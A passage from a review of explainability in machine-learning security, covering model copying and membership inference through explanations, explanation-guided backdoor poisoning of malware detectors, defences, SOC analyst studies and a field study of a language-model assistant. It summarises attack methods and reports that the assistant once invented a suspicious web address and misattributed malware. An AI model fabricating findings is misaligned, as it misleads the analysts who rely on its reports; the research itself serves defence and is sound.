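Counterfactuals reveal the position of the decision boundary. Suppose a detector flags any program that opens more than a certain number of network connections, and the limit could be any of 1,024 values. An attacker who sees only verdicts needs ten well-chosen queries to find the limit. One query is enough if the attacker also sees the smallest change that would have let the program pass, such as reducing its connections to 37. In one study in the review, an attacker used 1,000 queries and counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with a model of census data about 93% of the time.

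*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyzes this kind of copying mathematically. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents the first attack that produces exact functional copies of decision trees and collections of trees. The attack needs the best possible counterfactual for each query, but it uses fewer queries than earlier attacks. An exact copy matches the detector even on unusual files, where other surrogates may differ from it.

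Interpretable models tend to be the easiest to copy, since they have few weights or thresholds to find. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that closely copied a logistic regression on medical data with 100 queries, chosen using LIME or SHAP. The same attack failed on images, where explanations of single pixels provided too little information.

### Finding out whose records a model learned from

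In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a company trained a malware detector on files from breached organisations, confirming that one organisation's file was in the training data would reveal that the organisation had been breached.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether gradients reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to one of them barely affect the output, and its gradient is small for every feature. A record the model has not seen is more likely to lie near the boundary, where some features have large gradients. Shokri and colleagues tried to distinguish members of the training data from other records by how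 much the gradient varied across features. Half the records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
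| Census records | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The attack failed on the two models that did about as well on new records as on old ones, which suggests that they had memorised little. It also failed on the photographs, because gradients varied too much from one image to the next. Where it worked, it gave little extra to an attacker who could see more than the explanation, since combining the explanation with the model's prediction and error did no better than using the best of the three alone. The leak therefore matters most when a service returns only a label and an explanation.

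LIME and SmoothGrad revealed nothing in these tests, and Shokri and colleagues conjectured that methods based on altered inputs are generally safe. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) found that both methods can reveal which images a model was trained on. They attacked 15 explanation methods on three image datasets and measured the share of training images they could identify while wrongly including only 0.1% of other images. Guessing would identify 0.1%. On small photographs, the attack identified about 10% with either LIME or SmoothGrad. On traffic signs, it identified 81% with Anchors, a method that finds a set of features sufficient to determine the model's prediction.

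These are close to worst-case figures. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack 20 times and reported the best run, and the attacker's own data overlapped with the model's training data. Without the overlap, the rate for LIME fell to 4.6%. In the main attack, the members and non-members for the attacker's practice model also came from different sources. When both came from the same source, the rate was at most 0.52% for the seven methods tested, so the attack may partly have learned to tell the image sources apart.

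Attacks that use counterfactuals had mixed results in the studies that Oksuz and colleagues review. On one credit dataset, an attack based on the distance between a record and its counterfactual identified 5.1% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%, but it performed close to guessing in several other tests.

Explanations that consist of training examples leak data most directly. Influence functions, which investigators use to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, produce such explanations. Shokri and colleagues trained models on 2,000 hospital records and asked for the five most influential records behind each prediction. When they queried a training record, it appeared in its own explanation 63% of the time, which proves that it was in the training set. Unusual records were often more exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the patients, and the explanations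 revealed every one of them. An investigator inside the company can use this method without exposing anyone, but a public service that offered it would reveal training records to its users.

### Choosing what to poison

Explanations can also help an attacker plant a backdoor. Security companies train malware detectors partly on files that the public submits, and existing antivirus programs supply the labels. An attacker can therefore add files but cannot falsify their labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who submits harmless files that all carry the same marker, a set of particular values for a few features. The marker becomes the backdoor's trigger, and the attacker later puts it in malware so that the detector classifies the malware as harmless. SHAP values help the attacker choose the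 features by showing which ones influence the model most.

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on a detector made of many decision trees, trained on 600,000 Windows programs with 2,351 features each. Poisoning 1% of the training data with a marker of only eight features cut detection of marked malware to less than 3%, counting only malware that the clean model had caught. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network was harder to poison and still detected about 5% of the marked malware when the marker had 32 features.

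This attacker knew the model and could set any feature, which is unrealistic. An attacker who had to use a stand-in model to choose the features still cut detection to about 18%. The researchers then allowed changes only to the 17 features that their tool could alter without breaking a program. Detection was 45% when the attacker could query the real model and 55% when the attacker had only a stand-in. Keeping the model secret weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attacker computed the SHAP values independently, without any published explanation from the company.

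Pachl, Langer and colleagues describe in *A View on Vulnerabilites* how an attacker can alter a model so that its explanations change while its verdicts stay the same. A clean explanation therefore does not prove that the model is clean.

### Whether to publish a detector

Security engineers have long held that a system should not depend on its design staying secret. The principle comes from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It favours openness about how a detector works, because attackers will probably find out anyway and publication lets outside reviewers find the detector's faults. Shokri and colleagues follow this principle when they assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training settings.

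The opposing argument is that attackers can learn from a readable detector what to avoid. Milli and colleagues list this as a valid reason for keeping a model secret, since a published model may be easier to game. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits a cipher better than a classifier because a cipher has a short, random key that its owner can replace in seconds. An attacker who tries one wrong 128-bit key rules out one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities and learns almost nothing about the rest. A classifier has no such key. Its defender would like to hide the decision boundary, but every verdict reveals a little of it. Replacing the boundary means retraining, and a new model trained on similar data will probably have many of the same weaknesses, which is why a stand-in model was useful to the attackers in Severi's study. A classifier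 also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it, and publishing it makes those mistakes easier to find.

The principle is still a good rule for testing. When measuring how well a model resists attack, a defender can assume that attackers know all of it, and still keep it private to slow them down. Secrecy is a poor substitute for the test, because it can fail without the defender finding out.

Robust constraints reduce what an attacker gains by reading the model. A malware author who reads every weight of the monotone, evenly weighted toy detector learns only that evasion requires removing two features that the malware may need. If such a constraint is proved, publishing the model gives attackers little help with the changes that the proof covers. It can still help an attacker who finds a change outside the proof, such as hiding a feature from the program that extracts it. The case for publishing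 is therefore stronger for a model with verified limits on easy evasion than for one that is merely readable.

### Limiting what leaks

A company can limit who sees its explanations, for example by showing full attributions to its own analysts and only verdicts to people who submit files. But then a user such as a developer whose harmless app was flagged cannot find out what to fix. Access rules should also cover stored explanations, because an explanation can reveal the input it describes. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM that reconstructed people's private data from the Shapley values for that data, which did not have to be in the training set. An explanation of why a detector flagged an email may therefore need the same protection as the email.

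An attacker who can query a detector can compute explanations even if the company withholds them, because LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs. Some attacks that copy a model kept part of the advantage they gained from explanations when the attacker had to compute them this way.

Coarser explanations reveal less. A service could name the three most important features without their scores, or divide an image into fewer regions. Ben Hmida and colleagues found that using fewer regions made SHAP more private but less useful. Coarsening can also stop one attack but not another. SmoothGrad's averaging defeated the membership test of Shokri and colleagues, but Milli and colleagues could copy models from SmoothGrad explanations practically as fast as from raw gradients.

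Query limits slow attacks that need many queries, but they also hinder customers with many files to check. They work poorly where explanations are most informative, because an attack that needs only ten queries looks like normal use. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts.

Adding noise makes each explanation less exact. Ben Hmida and colleagues added noise, capped extreme attributions and set weak ones to zero. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME, they also searched for settings that leaked less. Together, these measures reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%. On small photographs, the share of training images identified through LIME fell from 10.3% to 0.1%, but it was still 14% with Anchors.

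Ben Hmida and colleagues reported an average utility loss of at most 3.3%, but they measured utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for every file would get a perfect score, so the figure is weak evidence that the explanations were still faithful. Noise can also fail against an attacker who adapts. If the service adds fresh noise each time, the attacker can average 100 explanations of the same file to reduce the noise to a tenth. One study of model copying found that altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by no more than 0.65 percentage points.

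A developer can add the noise during training instead. Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model, and explanations computed only from the finished model inherit the guarantee. It implies that

share of members identified ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, an ε of 1 limits the attacker to 0.27% of members. An ε of 8 gives a limit of 298%, which is no limit at all. Ben Hmida and colleagues used values from 8 to 10 in their comparison, and the models still lost between 2.5% and 10% of their performance. The guarantee also covers only the training records. It does not protect the file that a user submits for explanation, and an attacker can still copy the model.

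## How security teams use interpretable models and explanations

A company that limits who can see explanations of its models has to work out who needs them. Engineers, testers, SOC analysts and incident responders all want to know why a model behaves as it does, but they use explanations to make different decisions.

A security operations center (SOC) analyst usually has one alert and a few minutes to close or escalate it. Incident responders start from a known attack or failure and have to decide what to repair. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) describes how an explanation of why an alert is probably correct saves the analyst time, and how knowing the way an intruder got in helps a company block that route and write patches.

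| Group | Question | Main tools | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Has the model learned sensible features? | Rule lists, extracted decision trees, attributions for many inputs | Change the data or features and retrain |
| Testers | How could an attacker defeat the model? | Reading the rules, proofs of properties, backdoor scans, simulated attacks | Release the model, restrict it or send it back |
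| SOC analysts | Is this alert a real attack? | The rule that fired, attributions, similar past alerts, logs | Close the alert or escalate it |
| Incident responders | What caused this, and what would prevent a repeat? | Preserved records, reruns with edited inputs, searches of the training data | Remove the cause, repair the system or retrain the model |

A feature attribution describes only the model, which is what engineers and testers want to understand. SOC analysts mostly want to know about the attack. An attribution might show that an unusual process name raised an alert's score, but the analyst still has to find out whether somebody broke in.

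*PROVEX* (2025) marks the events that contributed most to an intrusion alert. In one example, a web server started a command shell, which it had never done before, and the shell then read a sensitive system file. An analyst can look up both events in the logs. However, the claim that these explanations help rests on the researchers' own analysis and feedback from their peers, not on tests with analysts.

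### What practitioners say they want

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners and showed them four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar examples and the history of the suspicious object. Participants thought these explanations would help them check whether a model was correct. They also wanted context to help them decide what to do next, such as links to earlier events, and worried that explanations might overload or mislead analysts.

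Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed cared more about whether a tool classified correctly than about whether they could understand it, and their main complaint was false positives. They did not find rule-based tools consistently easier to interpret than machine learning, especially when the rules were complex or someone else had written them. A short rule list may therefore be clear to its author but confuse the analyst who receives its alerts. Few participants considered resistance to attack an important reason for choosing a tool. The participants held a wide range of jobs, and only four listed alert analysis among their tasks.

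For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners who handle alerts in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that practitioners called false had correctly detected an event that was legitimate in that organisation. For example, a detector may be right that one machine is scanning the whole network, when the company's own security team has scheduled the scan. An explanation of the detector's decision will not settle such a case, because the analyst needs to know about the schedule. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that alarms be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable.

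For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Analysts who sort incoming alerts wanted a short summary, known signs of attack and a recommended action. Those who investigate escalated alerts preferred an account that linked several alerts into one sequence of events, and the most senior analysts wanted details of the model. Interviewees rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions while working on a live alert.

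Rastogi and colleagues drew a curve in which trust rises as explanations get more detailed, then falls when there is too much detail. They based it on ratings of what interviewees said about trust and detail, so it describes opinions and cannot show how much detail leads to the best decisions.

The doctoral researcher Raghvendra Singh conducted a further 32 interviews, described in the University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*. They suggest that AI tools can leave security professionals with fewer alerts but more work judging the explanations, confidence scores and evidence attached to each one. Professionals also consider whether they could defend a decision to a regulator or an internal auditor, so they may set aside a recommendation that is correct but hard to justify.

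### Measured accuracy and speed

There is much less evidence on whether explanations improve analysts' work. Only 14% of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues surveyed tested explanations on people. Field reports are also rare, though Megan Nyre-Yu and colleagues published one in 2022 on deploying an explanation tool in security operations.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which information to show for each network alert. The assistant learned from simulated analysts because the researchers had no suitable records from real ones. Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, each classified four alerts with all the features visible and four with only the features the assistant selected. Both conditions included SHAP explanations, so the experiment measured the effect of selecting information, not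 of adding an explanation.

With the ContextBuddy assistant, participants got 45 of 52 answers right (86.5%), up from 34 (65.4%) without it, and their average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. They were also more accurate than the assistant alone, which classified 75% of the alerts correctly. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were for alerts chosen as difficult false positives, which nobody had classified correctly with all the features visible.

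Participants performed better with the selected features than with the full set, but their average trust in the explanations was lower (4.95 versus 5.23). In a third condition, where they could switch between the two, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Singh and colleagues had expected the extra control to help, and experienced analysts might use it better.

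*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four per style. A counterfactual explanation, for example, could be that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Reported trust (0–100) |
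|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence score with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The written reason was the fastest to use but less accurate than the counterfactual, which took the most effort. The difference in accuracy between the counterfactual and the combined format was not statistically significant. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes counterfactuals as particularly suitable for SOCs because they suggest what to investigate, and these results partly support that view. However, Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not test verdicts without explanations, so the experiment can rank the styles but cannot show that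 any of them is better than a verdict alone.

Rastogi and colleagues also report a pilot in which analysts handled ten alerts. The average time fell from 4.1 minutes with basic explanations to 3.3 minutes with explanations adapted to the analyst's role. The researchers do not say how many analysts took part, so the result is weak evidence.

### An AI assistant in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed field evidence. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC) for 14 months and built a language-model assistant. Given an alert, the assistant searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It can only read data, so a mistake wastes an investigation but does not change any system.

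Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. At first it presented its findings as text. Analysts did not want to rely on the findings even when they were correct, because they could not tell a real search result from an invented one without repeating the search. They used the assistant only three times in the first four weeks. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and use rose to 47.9% of the SOC's alerts in the last four weeks.

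Other changes during the study, such as a new report layout, may also have increased use. But the screenshots addressed a specific complaint. Analysts wanted evidence about the alert that they could check quickly and attach to their own report. The screenshots did not explain how the language model worked, and a faithful account of its activations would probably not have met that need.

Analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which is suspicious in isolation but ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The assistant had no tool for looking up what was normal on that network.

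These figures measure adoption, not accuracy. The analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant and saw its report before deciding, and nobody independently checked their verdicts. They reused more of the text in drafts based on instructions they had written themselves than in drafts based on the original instructions, with median text similarity of 98.2% and 69.8% respectively. This may only show that people prefer reports in their own style.

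The evidence on speed is also uncertain. The three main users estimated that the assistant saved them 30% to 50% of their time. One closed alerts in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 minutes for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was, but the times without it are all estimates from memory.

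Banstola and colleagues cite a study of incident response by Kramer and colleagues, which covered 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote without help often left out critical details or contained errors. Analysts who worked with the model could produce more readable and consistent summaries with less effort.

### Over-reliance on plausible explanations

An explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing, and average accuracy may hide the problem. Suppose a detector is right about 90 of 100 alerts. Without explanations, an analyst corrects five of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules ten of its correct verdicts, leaving 85 right. If persuasive explanations lead the analyst to accept every verdict, the total rises to 90, but the analyst no longer catches any mistakes. That would help an attacker who has found a way to fool the detector.

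Several studies found signs of this risk. In Rajhans's experiment, people read written reasons quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, and novices trusted them too much. The professionals studied by Rastogi and colleagues were willing to accept less accurate systems if the explanations seemed relevant and well supported. When Singh and colleagues paired ContextBuddy with simulated analysts, the analysts changed about 15 correct decisions to wrong ones by accepting its suggestions. That is a small number in a large simulation, and the simulated analysts always chose the more confident prediction, so real people might behave differently.

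An analyst needs some idea of the right explanation to reject a wrong one. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC, including a scheduled scan and an unstable wireless connection. The analysts correctly decided whether the alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. So in at least 44% of the answers, the analyst made the right decision but gave a wrong or imprecise reason. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly.

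The study took place in a single SOC and did not test explanations from a model. Still, its results are another reason not to judge an explanation method by whether analysts agree with it. They also suggest that a confident colleague's second opinion is a weak safeguard unless the colleague checks the evidence.

An assistant can also draw a wrong conclusion from real evidence. In the SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, an alert about a harmless web request included, as background, a link to a known piece of malware. The assistant looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the user's computer. The lookup page was real, but nothing connected the malware to that computer. In another case, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

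Some designs are meant to keep the analyst thinking. ContextBuddy presents evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. Rajhans suggests telling users about gaps in the training data, such as a type of device the model has never seen. Experiments could test these ideas properly by including wrong verdicts and reporting accuracy on them separately, as Bogani and colleagues did with phishing emails. In that study, people who saw the model's concepts were better at resisting its mistakes, so explanations do not always increase over-reliance.

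### What standards require

ETSI's *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) describes two kinds of explicability. Static explicability is documentation that lets people without technical training understand a system's purpose, data and main processing steps. Run-time explicability, which requires static explicability first, means collecting reliable evidence while the system runs so that people can later judge whether an action was valid at the time.

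In the specification, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A complete and unambiguous statement of what the system is for and what the AI does | Concise, natural language |
| Data | Each source, its role and how the company verifies that it is authentic | How the company checks data quality and corrects bias |
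| Responsibility | Who is liable for each data source and processing step | Who is liable for dealing with a logged event |
| Logs | Which events the system records, with enough detail to identify what triggered them | The time, software versions, hardware and data involved |
| Accuracy | The expected accuracy and how the company measures it | Precision and recall on both fixed and live data |

Precision can be much lower on live data, where attacks are rare, than on a test set.

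These requirements concern records more than explanation methods. ETSI mentions layer-wise relevance propagation and notes that explanation methods have exposed shortcuts, but it does not require companies to use them. A company could meet the specification with an opaque neural network and good documentation. ETSI warns that recording every decision in detail could overload a fast system, so it lets companies choose which events to log. Investigators might not be able to rerun an incident from a log that contained only the required details, because ETSI only recommends recording the software version and the data.

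ETSI's baseline security standard covers the wider system. Its 13 principles include enabling human responsibility, documenting data, models and prompts, and monitoring the system's behaviour. The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA are entirely advisory. They include advice on interpretability and on logging inputs, such as prompts, to support audits and investigations.

ETSI standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the EU's AI Act is law. As ETSI notes, the Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This gives investigators a record of what happened, but not necessarily an explanation of the model's decision.

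### Computing time, skill and access

The choice of explanation method can determine whether a security operations center (SOC) can explain every alert. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, of which analysts ignore 62%. At the speeds Warnecke and colleagues measured, layer-wise relevance propagation would explain a day's alerts in about three minutes, while LEMNA would take about 192 hours, or a full day on eight computers. A SOC could reduce the work by explaining only the alerts that analysts open.

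Reading an explanation can take longer than computing it. In Rajhans's experiment, people took 4.5 seconds longer with counterfactuals than with written reasons. That difference would add nearly two hours of work a day across the roughly 1,456 daily alerts that an average SOC does not ignore. Whether the extra accuracy justifies the time depends on how much damage a missed attack would do. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists slow explanations during live investigations as a persistent barrier, along with poor integration into analysts' tools and formats that do not correspond to security concepts.

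Teams also need people who understand both the explanation method and the network. In the botnet example from Nadeem and colleagues, only someone who could inspect the training data could make sense of the weight on the remote desktop port, and SOC analysts usually cannot inspect that data. The university's assistant needed two researchers who learned the analysts' work by doing it. Moving it to another SOC would mean adapting its tools and instructions, because they reflect one organisation's systems and procedures.

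Customers of a hosted model usually cannot use white-box methods, probes or natural language autoencoders unless the provider runs them. Black-box methods such as LIME still work, but customers pay for every query, and the provider may have changed the model since the incident. Customers can also ask a language model to explain its behavior, although Anthropic's investigation showed how misleading such an account can be.

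Running a model locally avoids some of these problems. The university SOC ran downloadable models with 20 to 35 billion parameters, mainly one with 30 billion, on a single computer and kept its network data in-house. With the weights, a team could in principle train probes or trace an output through the model's attention. It would need staff who could do that work and check the results, in addition to the analysts who handle the alerts.
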